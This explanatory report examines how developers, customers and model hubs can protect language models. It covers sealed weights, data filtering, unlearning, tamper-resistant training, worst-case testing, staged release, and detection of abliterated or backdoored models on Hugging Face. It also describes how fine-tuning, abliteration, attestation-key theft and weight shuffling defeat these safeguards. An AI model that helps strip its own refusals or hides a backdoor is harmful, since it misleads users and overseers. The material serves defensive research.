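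Microsoft's Foundry Local can run large models on systems disconnected from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft supplies the platform, but each model's licence determines whether the customer may change the weights. A disconnected machine can't call a filter hosted in Azure, so the customer needs one that runs locally. The local installation may not include the filters that Azure applies to the same model.

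### Running weights that the customer can't copy

Confidential computing lets a developer put a model on a customer's machine without handing over a usable copy. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes one such scheme.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a policy that identifies each approved program by its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The customer starts the software in a protected part of the machine, where even its own administrators can't read the memory.
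3. The processor computes the hash of the software and signs the result with a key tied to the chip.
4. A key server checks the signature and compares the hash with the policy. If they match, it sends the decryption key into the protected memory.
5. The model runs there, and the customer sees only prompts and answers.

The developer can make a filter part of the approved software. If the hospital removes the filter, the hash changes and the key server withholds the key. This means the filter passes the reversal test even on a machine the developer can't reach. The developer can protect a probe in the same way.

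Keys that expire also let the developer withdraw the model. If each key lasts 30 days and the approved software enforces the expiry date, the model will stop working within a month after the developer stops renewing keys. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry each renewal in. A military customer would probably refuse such a model, since it could stop working in the middle of an operation.

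The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, such as an on-premise customer. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, used a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory to recover keys that Intel machines use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can forge the proof in step 3 and get the weights sent to an unprotected machine. Sealing therefore works best with a customer that doesn't want to steal the model but might be careless or have a dishonest employee. For a hostile customer, the developer would also need locked rooms, tamper-evident hardware and inspections.

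Encryption doesn't stop a customer from training another model on the installed model's answers. A developer that receives no logs can't see the thousands of systematic queries this requires. Attestation proves which software is running, but not whether the customer is using it for a permitted purpose.

Sealed weights also limit what the customer can inspect. Michael complained that the Department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. A customer that can't read the weights or activations can only test the model's answers, unless the developer includes inspection tools in the approved software.

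### Terms to settle before installation

A seller can enforce a limit on use only if it can learn that the buyer has broken it. OpenAI's right to terminate, for example, helps only if its classifiers or staff find a breach. The seller may not need to see the prompts. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so a contract could give Anthropic a monthly count of high scores, or let a cleared outside reviewer examine them. Customers of a hosted service can get something similar through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but an air-gapped customer has to arrange for someone to take the results off the system.

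In its brief, Anthropic proposed measures that the Department could have used instead of the designation, including acceptance criteria, limits on deployment for particular missions, operational controls for specific uses and tailored clauses for subcontractors. Commercial buyers and sellers can use these too. The table lists what the two sides should agree on.

| Subject | What to settle |
|---|---|
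| Weights | Whether the buyer receives readable or sealed weights, may fine-tune them, and must delete them when the contract ends |
| Acceptance | Which tests the model must pass, including tests of wrongful refusals on the buyer's real work |
| Updates | Who tests a new version, how long testing may take, and how long the seller supports the old one |
| Filters and probes | Who runs them, whether they block or only record, and who may change the thresholds |
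| Logs | What the buyer stores, for how long, who may read it, and what the seller receives |
| Incidents | How soon each side must report a fault or serious misuse, and which records the buyer must preserve |
| Withdrawal | Who can order a shutdown, on what grounds, and how quickly the buyer must comply |
| Resale | Which of these terms bind contractors that build the model into their own products |

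The buyer and seller should agree on deadlines for updates and withdrawal, because the buyer wants time to test and the seller wants dangerous faults fixed quickly. They could allow 30 days for an ordinary update and three for an urgent one, after which the buyer must install it or stop using the affected function. Shutting down a model that other systems depend on takes longer. The Department gave its own staff and contractors up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so a hospital that promises to stop using a model within a day should have a tested replacement ready.

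The two sides also need a procedure for exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. He later described this as an approval role in military decisions. Anthropic says it never asked for such a role and offered contract language disclaiming any veto. A contract can avoid this dispute by stating who decides, how quickly they must answer, and what the buyer may do if they don't.

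## What a developer can do before publishing weights

A company that installs a model on a customer's machines can at least include terms for updates, logs and withdrawal in the contract. A developer that publishes its weights can attach a licence, but it usually doesn't know who has downloaded them, and the people it has most reason to worry about will ignore the terms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans on abusive users depend on control over access. The developer can't apply these measures to every copy, so it has to rely on what it built into the weights before release.

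A developer can't correct a mistake in every copy of a model after publishing the weights. If OpenAI took a week to replace flawed files for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, people would download the flawed version roughly 700,000 more times at the rate Casper and colleagues report, though some of these downloads would probably be repeats. Users could switch to the corrected version, but anyone who found the flaw useful could keep the old one.

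Many people alter published models to make them less safe. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Filtering the pretraining data

If a model was never trained on text about how to make a virus more infectious, an attacker who removes its refusals still won't get a good answer. Developers can try to achieve this by removing documents on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a complete corpus and some on filtered versions.

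They chose biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and measured knowledge that is harmless in itself but closely related to biological weapons.

1. A language model reads 24,453 scientific documents on the subject and lists their key terms.
2. A simple program searches every document in the corpus for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, stay in.
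3. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, reads the rest. It can tell a paper on altering a pathogen from a news story that merely mentions one.
4. The developer removes the documents that the classifier flags and trains the model on what is left.

The third step saves useful text but may let some dangerous documents through. For the main part of training, the researchers skipped it and removed every document that the word search caught, 8.42% of the total. For the final part, which used higher-quality text, they tried filtering with and without the third step. The word search alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%.

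Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the whole filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 processors. But a developer that decides to filter after training its model must pretrain again, so a hospital or a typical downstream developer can't use this method.

### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

The researchers tested the models with a public multiple-choice exam on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no visible loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

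The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of scientific text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the defenses applied after pretraining had withstood. This is the strongest published result for any safeguard in open weights. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could run a much longer one.

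Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't bring the dangerous knowledge back either, so an organisation like the hospital could adapt a filtered model to its letters without accidentally restoring that knowledge.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it could read the relevant abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such papers itself. The researchers argue that the model adds little in that case, because the person could have searched too, although a capable model might still save them time in combining the information.

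A developer that runs its own service could use the same property by serving a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of the missing biology only for approved researchers.

The researchers also tried to make models misinformed, not just ignorant, by training them on documents with deliberately false biology. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on the exam. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

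### The contrary result from gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. To look for an effect, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally on biology, although gpt-oss should have done worse if the data changes had reduced its ability.

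The two studies may not contradict each other. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on their subject, whereas a model that sees half as many biology papers may still see each important fact many times. *Deep Ignorance* also makes a cleaner comparison, because its models differed only in their data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways. But gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from the few documents that get past a filter. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. They also complain that developers rarely say how much data they removed, which makes such results hard to compare.

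According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has done poorly on very narrow scientific topics. It also does less to make a model durably polite or inclined to refuse, since a few examples can teach the opposite behaviour. Filters have to work in many languages, and a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of an expensive training run.

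### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking is hard to filter out of a model's training because finding a weakness in a program requires much the same knowledge as writing a good program. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model introduced in October 2026. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but kept the material for general coding skills.

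The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model scored 33%. The measures therefore removed 9.5 points from what would have been a 57.5-point rise, or about a sixth of it. Most of the gain in hacking ability apparently came with the model's general improvement.

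How Moonshot made the model may also have limited the effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Leaving hacking material out of that later training doesn't remove what K3 had already learned. Someone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in, and the two scores don't measure how long that would take.

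Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would extend what AI can do in hacking. A small reduction in the model's hacking ability can achieve that if closed models are already better at it.

### Unlearning

After pretraining a model, a developer can try to suppress particular knowledge through further training, which researchers call unlearning. The developer needs the weights, documents containing the knowledge to suppress, and documents containing the knowledge to keep. Unlearning doesn't require the original corpus, so a downstream developer with suitable documents can do it too.

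O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one of the best of these methods, circuit breaking, which trains low-rank updates at several layers of the model. The updates are trained to leave activations unchanged on documents to keep and to turn them in an unrelated direction on documents to forget, so that the dot product of the original and new activations is zero. In a model with only two activations, (3, 0) might become (0, 3), since 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0. Later layers then no longer receive the pattern their output depended on.

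Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. It also stopped the model from using a biology abstract in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But fine-tuning the model on ordinary Wikipedia text soon restored the suppressed knowledge. An attacker would therefore not need biology documents, and the hospital could undo the protection by accident.

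Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. Further training can then remove the wrapper much faster than it could teach the abilities from scratch.

Models with both filtering and circuit breaking performed best across the individual attacks. None of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the missing information in the prompt.

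### Training against a simulated attack

In tamper-resistant training, the developer assumes that someone will fine-tune the model on harmful data and simulates that attack during training.

1. It copies the current weights and trains the copy briefly on harmful examples.
2. It measures what the attack achieved, for example whether the copy still refuses.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while preserving refusals and ordinary skills.
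4. It repeats the cycle many times, then publishes the original and discards the copies.

In symbols, the training minimises

L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

Here θ is the model's weights and θ′ is the attacked copy's weights. L measures how poorly the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones, R measures the attacker's success, and λ sets how much that success counts. In a method called Booster, R is the amount by which one simulated attack step reduces the model's error on harmful answers. If the step cuts that error from 5 to 3, R is 2, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1. Training then favours weights from which the same step would cut the error less.

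In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025. They point out that an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense can try to prevent either. Most of the fifteen try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let the model learn it but try to make the model useless in the process. One of these, CTRAP, trains the model so that after a simulated attack it produces only an error message in ordinary conversation.

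Several of the defenses work without simulating an attack. Some train the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations change slightly. Others scramble the model's internal representation of harmful text, or arrange its weights so that training on harmful examples damages its ordinary skills.

Some of these defenses need no harmful examples. Vaccine, for instance, trains the model on refusals while disturbing its activations. Methods that simulate an attack need harmful examples as well as alignment data, and more computing in each round of training. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method, TAR, out of their comparison because it was delicate and required a lot of computing, and because earlier tests had shown that it damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

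The developer has to choose the length of the simulated attack it prepares for, and can't change it after release. An attacker can then train for longer than that.

### How well the defenses hold up

Papers on these defenses often report that a model withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, several hundred steps are usually enough to defeat them. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to replace these conflicting claims with results from a common test.

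Researchers tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defenses built in. They attacked each one with nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless data to directly changing the model's internal representations. For each model and attack, they searched for the version of the attack that most damaged the safeguards while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but were too damaged to be much help.

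A separate model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly they complied. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the average score above 0.74. That is the result for an attacker who tries many approaches and keeps the best, so a careless attacker might do worse. The benchmark also concentrates on refusals, and a model trained on filtered data might comply just as readily without being able to answer correctly.

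Zloczower and colleagues tested the simplest change an attacker could make, which is to fine-tune for longer. They applied six of the fifteen defenses to four models and ran the same extended harmful fine-tuning on all of them. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. In one set of runs on Llama 3.1, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

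One defense, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the model Zephyr throughout. But even before the attack, the defended model scored only 42.5% on general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. In some other runs, the attack also damaged the model's general ability, which counts as a partial success for the defender. Each run was a single trial with one set of harmful data, and VAA might fail on Zephyr too if the attacker trained for longer.

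The table compares the measures a developer can build into the weights.

| Measure | What the developer needs | When it acts | What overcame it in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | The corpus, a filter and a complete training run | Before pretraining | Putting the missing information in the prompt |
| Circuit breaking | The weights, documents to forget and documents to keep | After pretraining | Fine-tuning on ordinary text |
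| Tamper-resistant training | The weights, alignment data and, for many methods, harmful examples | During or after alignment | Longer harmful fine-tuning, in most cases |

Tamper-resistant training may still be worth using against people who give up easily. But when a capability could help someone cause mass casualties, a developer shouldn't rely on this training and should assume that attackers will remove the model's refusals.

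### Testing the worst case before release

If attackers will remove a model's refusals, the developer needs to know what the model can do without them. An ordinary safety test can hide those abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and improved its biology skills, it scored higher than human experts.

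OpenAI's researchers call this method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, relevant data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training tools to make two versions, one as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other as capable as possible in hacking. OpenAI didn't release either version.

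They then asked how dangerous these versions were in absolute terms. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High capability" threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the threshold, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The hacking version also did worse than o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field.

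OpenAI also asked what the release would add to the models people could already download. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the worst-case version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models in the same way, so the real difference was probably smaller.

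Thinking Machines followed a similar approach for Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open-weight models it released in 2026. As Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains, neither was among the most capable models in the world, so the company mainly asked whether they would add to the risk from existing open models. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, and paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

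- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm.
- FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking capabilities.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how much harm they could do, and concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk.

When many developers in turn compare their models with what is already available, small increases in danger can add up. Suppose five releases each score 4 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the fifth model scores 20 points above the starting point. A fixed threshold like OpenAI's prevents this, provided the developer is willing to keep the weights private when a model crosses it.

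A worst-case test also uses only the attack methods available at the time. The weights will still be available when someone invents a better way to train them or better tools for them to use. A developer should therefore leave a margin below its threshold, particularly if it lacks the training expertise of a company like OpenAI and may have underestimated what others could make the model do.

### Staged release

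Before publishing the weights, a developer can offer the model through its own service. During that period it controls the filters and logs, sees how people try to misuse the model, and can still withdraw it. Thinking Machines Lab suggests stages such as monitored access over the internet, fine-tuning on the developer's machines, and early access for approved defenders. The lab would widen access only as the evidence supports it.

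Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and interface on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It had done much the same with Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested K3 together between those two dates.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, scored 24%. TechInformed reports that the two agencies also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot has since published the weights.

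In eleven days, a developer can measure a problem like this but can hardly fix it. It might have time for more refusal training, but not for a new pretraining run on filtered data. Promising a publication date in advance also makes it harder for the developer to act on what it finds. It could instead announce the test results that the model must achieve before publication and leave the date open.

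Some models stay in an early stage of release for a long time. According to Just Security, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to about 50 industry partners so that they could strengthen their defenses before others had similar hacking tools. A developer that limits access this way can decide later whether to widen it.

### The cases for publishing and for holding back

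Thinking Machines argues that people should be able to shape the models they work with, because they know best what those models should do. Every model reflects the assumptions of the people who trained it, and open weights let others examine and change those assumptions. The company warns that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and run AI could become concentrated in a few labs.

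Publishing weights also helps safety research, because outsiders need the weights to build a probe or test a tamper-resistant defense. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time.

Publishing weights can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital that isn't allowed to send its code or records to an outside service could run such a model on its own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped to foil attempts to exploit one in 2025. Google didn't have to publish any weights for this, so the example is better evidence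 for giving defenders good tools than for publishing weights. However, a programme that gives only 50 partners access to such tools leaves out most hospitals.

The same tools help attackers, who can use them without waiting for anyone's approval. A defender may need weeks to test a patch and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs to find only one unpatched machine. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can reliably predict which side will gain more from a given tool. They cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

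Monitoring also deters attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers who used the best hosted models risked being seen by the operator, which helped to limit their use of AI. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because attackers can run it privately and easily train it to comply with any request. This is a serious downside of publishing weights that a test of the model's abilities doesn't measure. A model that leaves no logs with anyone else is more useful to a criminal than a monitored model that is equally good at hacking.

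Uren (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the progress of open models. It argues that once they have closed much of the gap, restricting one closed model like Mythos no longer keeps dangerous hacking skills away from attackers. That argument is convincing for skills that other downloadable models already have, but in July it was weaker for the hardest attacks. K3 did not gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20. Holding back a model with that ability would still have denied attackers a skill they couldn't get from a downloadable model.

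Governments may make some of these decisions for developers. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. If these controls apply to model weights, a company like Moonshot might have to remove more than it did from K3.1 Pro, or keep the weights in China.

A developer can't reverse the publication of a model's weights, so waiting lets it decide later, when defenders may be better prepared. This is a good reason to wait when the result of a worst-case test is close to the threshold. It is a weaker reason when an equally capable model is already available, since waiting then denies researchers and small organisations a useful model without denying attackers much.

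The developer can also make different choices for different subjects. In biology, it could publish a model trained on filtered data and offer the missing knowledge only to approved researchers, through its own service. The small change in K3.1 Pro's score suggests that this would be much harder for hacking, where a model that is good at programming may unavoidably be good at hacking too.

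## What model hubs can inspect and remove

Most people get a model's published weights from a model hub. One hub, Hugging Face, hosted more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

A hub often holds a model and thousands of its derivatives. It has their weights, their download counts, the uploaders' descriptions and any parent model the uploaders name. The original developer may never receive the derivatives, so the hub is often better placed to compare them. But the hub has no record of what people do with a model after downloading it, so it can't tell whether a download serves a single laptop or an app with a million users.

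The table separates what Hugging Face does now from what it could do with the same files.

| Measure | What Hugging Face does now | What its holdings would also permit |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanning | Scans files and shows the results | Refusing files in formats that can run code |
| Gated access | Lets uploaders put conditions on downloads | Imposing its own conditions on risky models |
| Safety testing | Looks for violations and takes reports from users | Testing language models before publishing them |
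| Weight comparison | Publishes a hash for each file | Tracing descent and finding derivatives that have lost their refusals |
| Labelling | Provides model descriptions and content tags | Adding labels based on its own tests |
| Removal | Removes content and suspends accounts | Blocking altered copies of models it has removed |

### Malware scanning

Model files in Pickle, a common format, can contain malicious code that runs when someone opens them. Hugging Face began scanning model files in November 2021. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes an upload that falsely claimed to come from the genetic-testing company 23andMe and contained code that searched for AWS passwords. People downloaded it thousands of times before anyone spotted it. Hugging Face deleted it after a warning and has since added an outside company's scanner,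 whose results users see before they download a file.

Scanners can miss files packaged in an unusual way. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports on two malicious models compressed with 7z instead of the usual ZIP. Two scanners found no problem, and a third apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle.

Some newer formats store only numbers, which closes this route, but the software that loads a model can also have flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Hugging Face's Diffusers library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. A hospital trying out a downloaded model should therefore load it first on an isolated machine, even if the hub's scan found nothing.

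A clean malware scan is no evidence about how a model will answer. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests is still an ordinary file of numbers, and malware scanners aren't designed to detect that change.

### Gated access

An uploader can require people to log in, accept terms or wait for approval before they download a model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested how well abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse, works on recent models. It published five altered versions of OLMo-2-32B behind a gate that approves everyone automatically. The gate records who asked for the weights and gives the uploader their contact details, but it doesn't limit who can download them.

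The study found altered versions already public for nine of its ten base models, all except OLMo-2-32B. Strictly gating access to a new altered version of any of those nine would have achieved little, since people could download an existing one. The study did not release any of its altered versions of Gemma-2-27B because Google's terms prohibit attempts to get around safety filters, but someone else had already published an altered version of that model.

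A hub could instead require manual approval and check each applicant's identity and purpose. If a check took 15 minutes, one reviewer could handle about 32 requests a day, so manual approval would suit a few especially dangerous models but not thousands. Manual approval also fails the reversal test, because any approved person can upload a copy somewhere that doesn't require approval.

### Testing uploads

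A hub can run the models it stores. Before publishing each new language model, it could send the model a standard set of harmful requests and have another model score the answers. Casper and colleagues note that hubs struggle to find models that break their rules and that testing thousands of models is expensive.

A large hub might still be able to afford a basic test. If the test took ten minutes on one processor rented at $2 an hour, testing 3 million models would take 500,000 processor-hours and cost $1 million. The total would be higher because the largest models need many processors and tests of hacking ability take far longer. The hub could start with the models people download most.

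The results are harder to interpret, because a base checkpoint may answer harmful requests without anyone having tampered with it, and a model that the hospital fine-tuned on its letters may have lost some refusals by accident. If the hub removed every model that failed the test, it would remove both. Comparing each model with its parent would show which ones had changed, but not whether the uploader intended the change.

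### Establishing a model's descent

Uploaders can leave out a model's parent or name the wrong one. A hub that has both sets of weights can check for itself.

1. It compares the files' hashes. If they match, the files are identical. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't rule out a close relationship.
2. It compares the models' designs, such as the number of layers and the size of each weight matrix.
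3. If the designs match, it compares the weights in corresponding positions.

Suppose three weights in the parent are (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) and the same three in the upload are (0.51, −0.20, 0.08). Their cosine similarity is about 0.999. Two models trained separately would normally have a similarity near zero across millions of weights, so a value this high across that many is strong evidence that the upload was derived from the parent.

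Compression rounds a model's weights to save space, which changes the file's hash but leaves the weights close to the parent model's. A merge combines the weights of several models, so it may resemble more than one parent. Comparing weights can't detect that a model was trained on another model's answers, since the two models' weights needn't be similar.

Comparing weights doesn't require running either model. A model with seven billion weights is about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so the hub would read about 28 GB for each pair. An ordinary server can do that in minutes. Checking an upload against every possible parent would take much longer, but the second step would eliminate most of those parents.

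An uploader can try to hide which model theirs was fine-tuned from. *Watch the Weights*, the method for monitoring fine-tuned models through their weight changes, acknowledges that shuffling a model's internal dimensions could defeat it, because the weights would no longer line up with the parent's. But the difference between the two sets of weights would then be unusually large, which would itself be a warning.

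Reliable lineage information would also help honest users. If a developer found a fault in a model, the hub could warn everyone maintaining a derivative, including those who got the model through two or three intermediaries.

### Finding lost refusals and hidden behavior

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) combines two measurements to detect whether someone has removed a model's refusals. The first tests how clearly the model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests, compared with a reference model. The second measures how the model's weights differ from its parent's. The weight measurement catches some of the more elaborate ways of removing refusals that the activation measurement misses, but it also flags harmless low-rank updates, which the activation measurement helps rule out.

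The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95. On model families it had not seen, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.89. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered models the detector catches and the share of unaltered models it clears.

The detector is too inaccurate for automatic removal across a whole hub. Suppose 12,000 of a hub's 3 million models have had their refusals removed, and the detector correctly classifies 89% of those and 89% of the rest. It would catch about 10,700 of the altered models and wrongly flag about 329,000 others. A hub could reduce the false alarms by checking only derivatives of models that were trained to refuse, then testing the flagged models with harmful requests before deciding which to remove.

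A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input, is harder to find. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make AI agents use their software tools in hidden ways. On standard evaluations, the poisoned models scored about the same as models fine-tuned on harmless data, so they would probably pass a hub's ordinary tests.

At both model sizes tested, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from its parent's than the harmless model's had. The study measured this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 50% of the parent's weights in a matrix are below zero and 53% of the derivative's are, the gap at zero is 0.03. The statistic is the largest such gap at any value, and each model's score was the highest result for any of its matrices. Activations separated the poisoned and harmless models clearly at eight billion weights but only barely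 at four billion.

However, the harmless model was trained with the same recipe on the same data, minus the poisoned half. A hub rarely has the data to train such a model. It could use other derivatives of the same parent as a rough baseline, but an honest uploader's model might then look suspicious if it was trained for longer or on more unusual data.

### Counts of altered models

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models (models with their safeguards removed), up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station.

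The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. They then had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 repositories they found.

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
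| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| **Total** | **12,360** |
| False positives | 5,367 |

Compressed copies outnumbered originals by more than two to one. Compressed models can run on cheaper machines, so a hub that removed only the originals would leave many of the most convenient versions online.

Removing models by keyword risks removing the wrong ones, since about 30% of the repositories the search found did not belong in any of the four categories. The search may also have missed altered models with ordinary names from less prolific uploaders, so the true total could be higher.

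### Labels

Hugging Face encourages uploaders to document their models' limits and intended uses. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which helps people avoid violent or sexual content they did not ask for.

A label such as "refuses far less often than its parent" would help the hospital, which might otherwise choose an altered model because it was small and popular. The hub would have to base the label on its own tests, since an uploader who wants to mislead people won't add it. The label would also help people looking for a model without refusals, but they can already search for "abliterated" or "uncensored".

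### Hugging Face's removal policy

Hugging Face's April 2025 content policy, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, lets the company remove or disable content, including models, and suspend or terminate accounts. The company can also "unrank" content, which presumably makes it harder to find without deleting it.

The hacking clauses in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* prohibit content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Another clause archived by ConductAtlas lets the company moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances.

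These rules don't settle what to do with a model whose refusals have been removed. It may write malware if asked, but its maker may not have designed it for that. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported on 11 November that the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July. Heretic is a tool for removing refusals.

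In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, although users had to accept conditions to get the files. Other uploaders' models advertised for offensive hacking also stayed up, including one that its makers say generated working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

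Hugging Face had answered a similar question about tools for making deepfake pornography in July 2025. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not respond to a follow-up question about whether the company was looking for such models itself or relying on others to find them.

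According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The uploader can respond and others can see the complaint, but the discussion may also draw attention to a dangerous model. The company also accepts reports by email, which would be better in such cases.

Experts disagree about removing models' safeguards and sharing the results. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, argued that removing refusals only makes a model answer questions and doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

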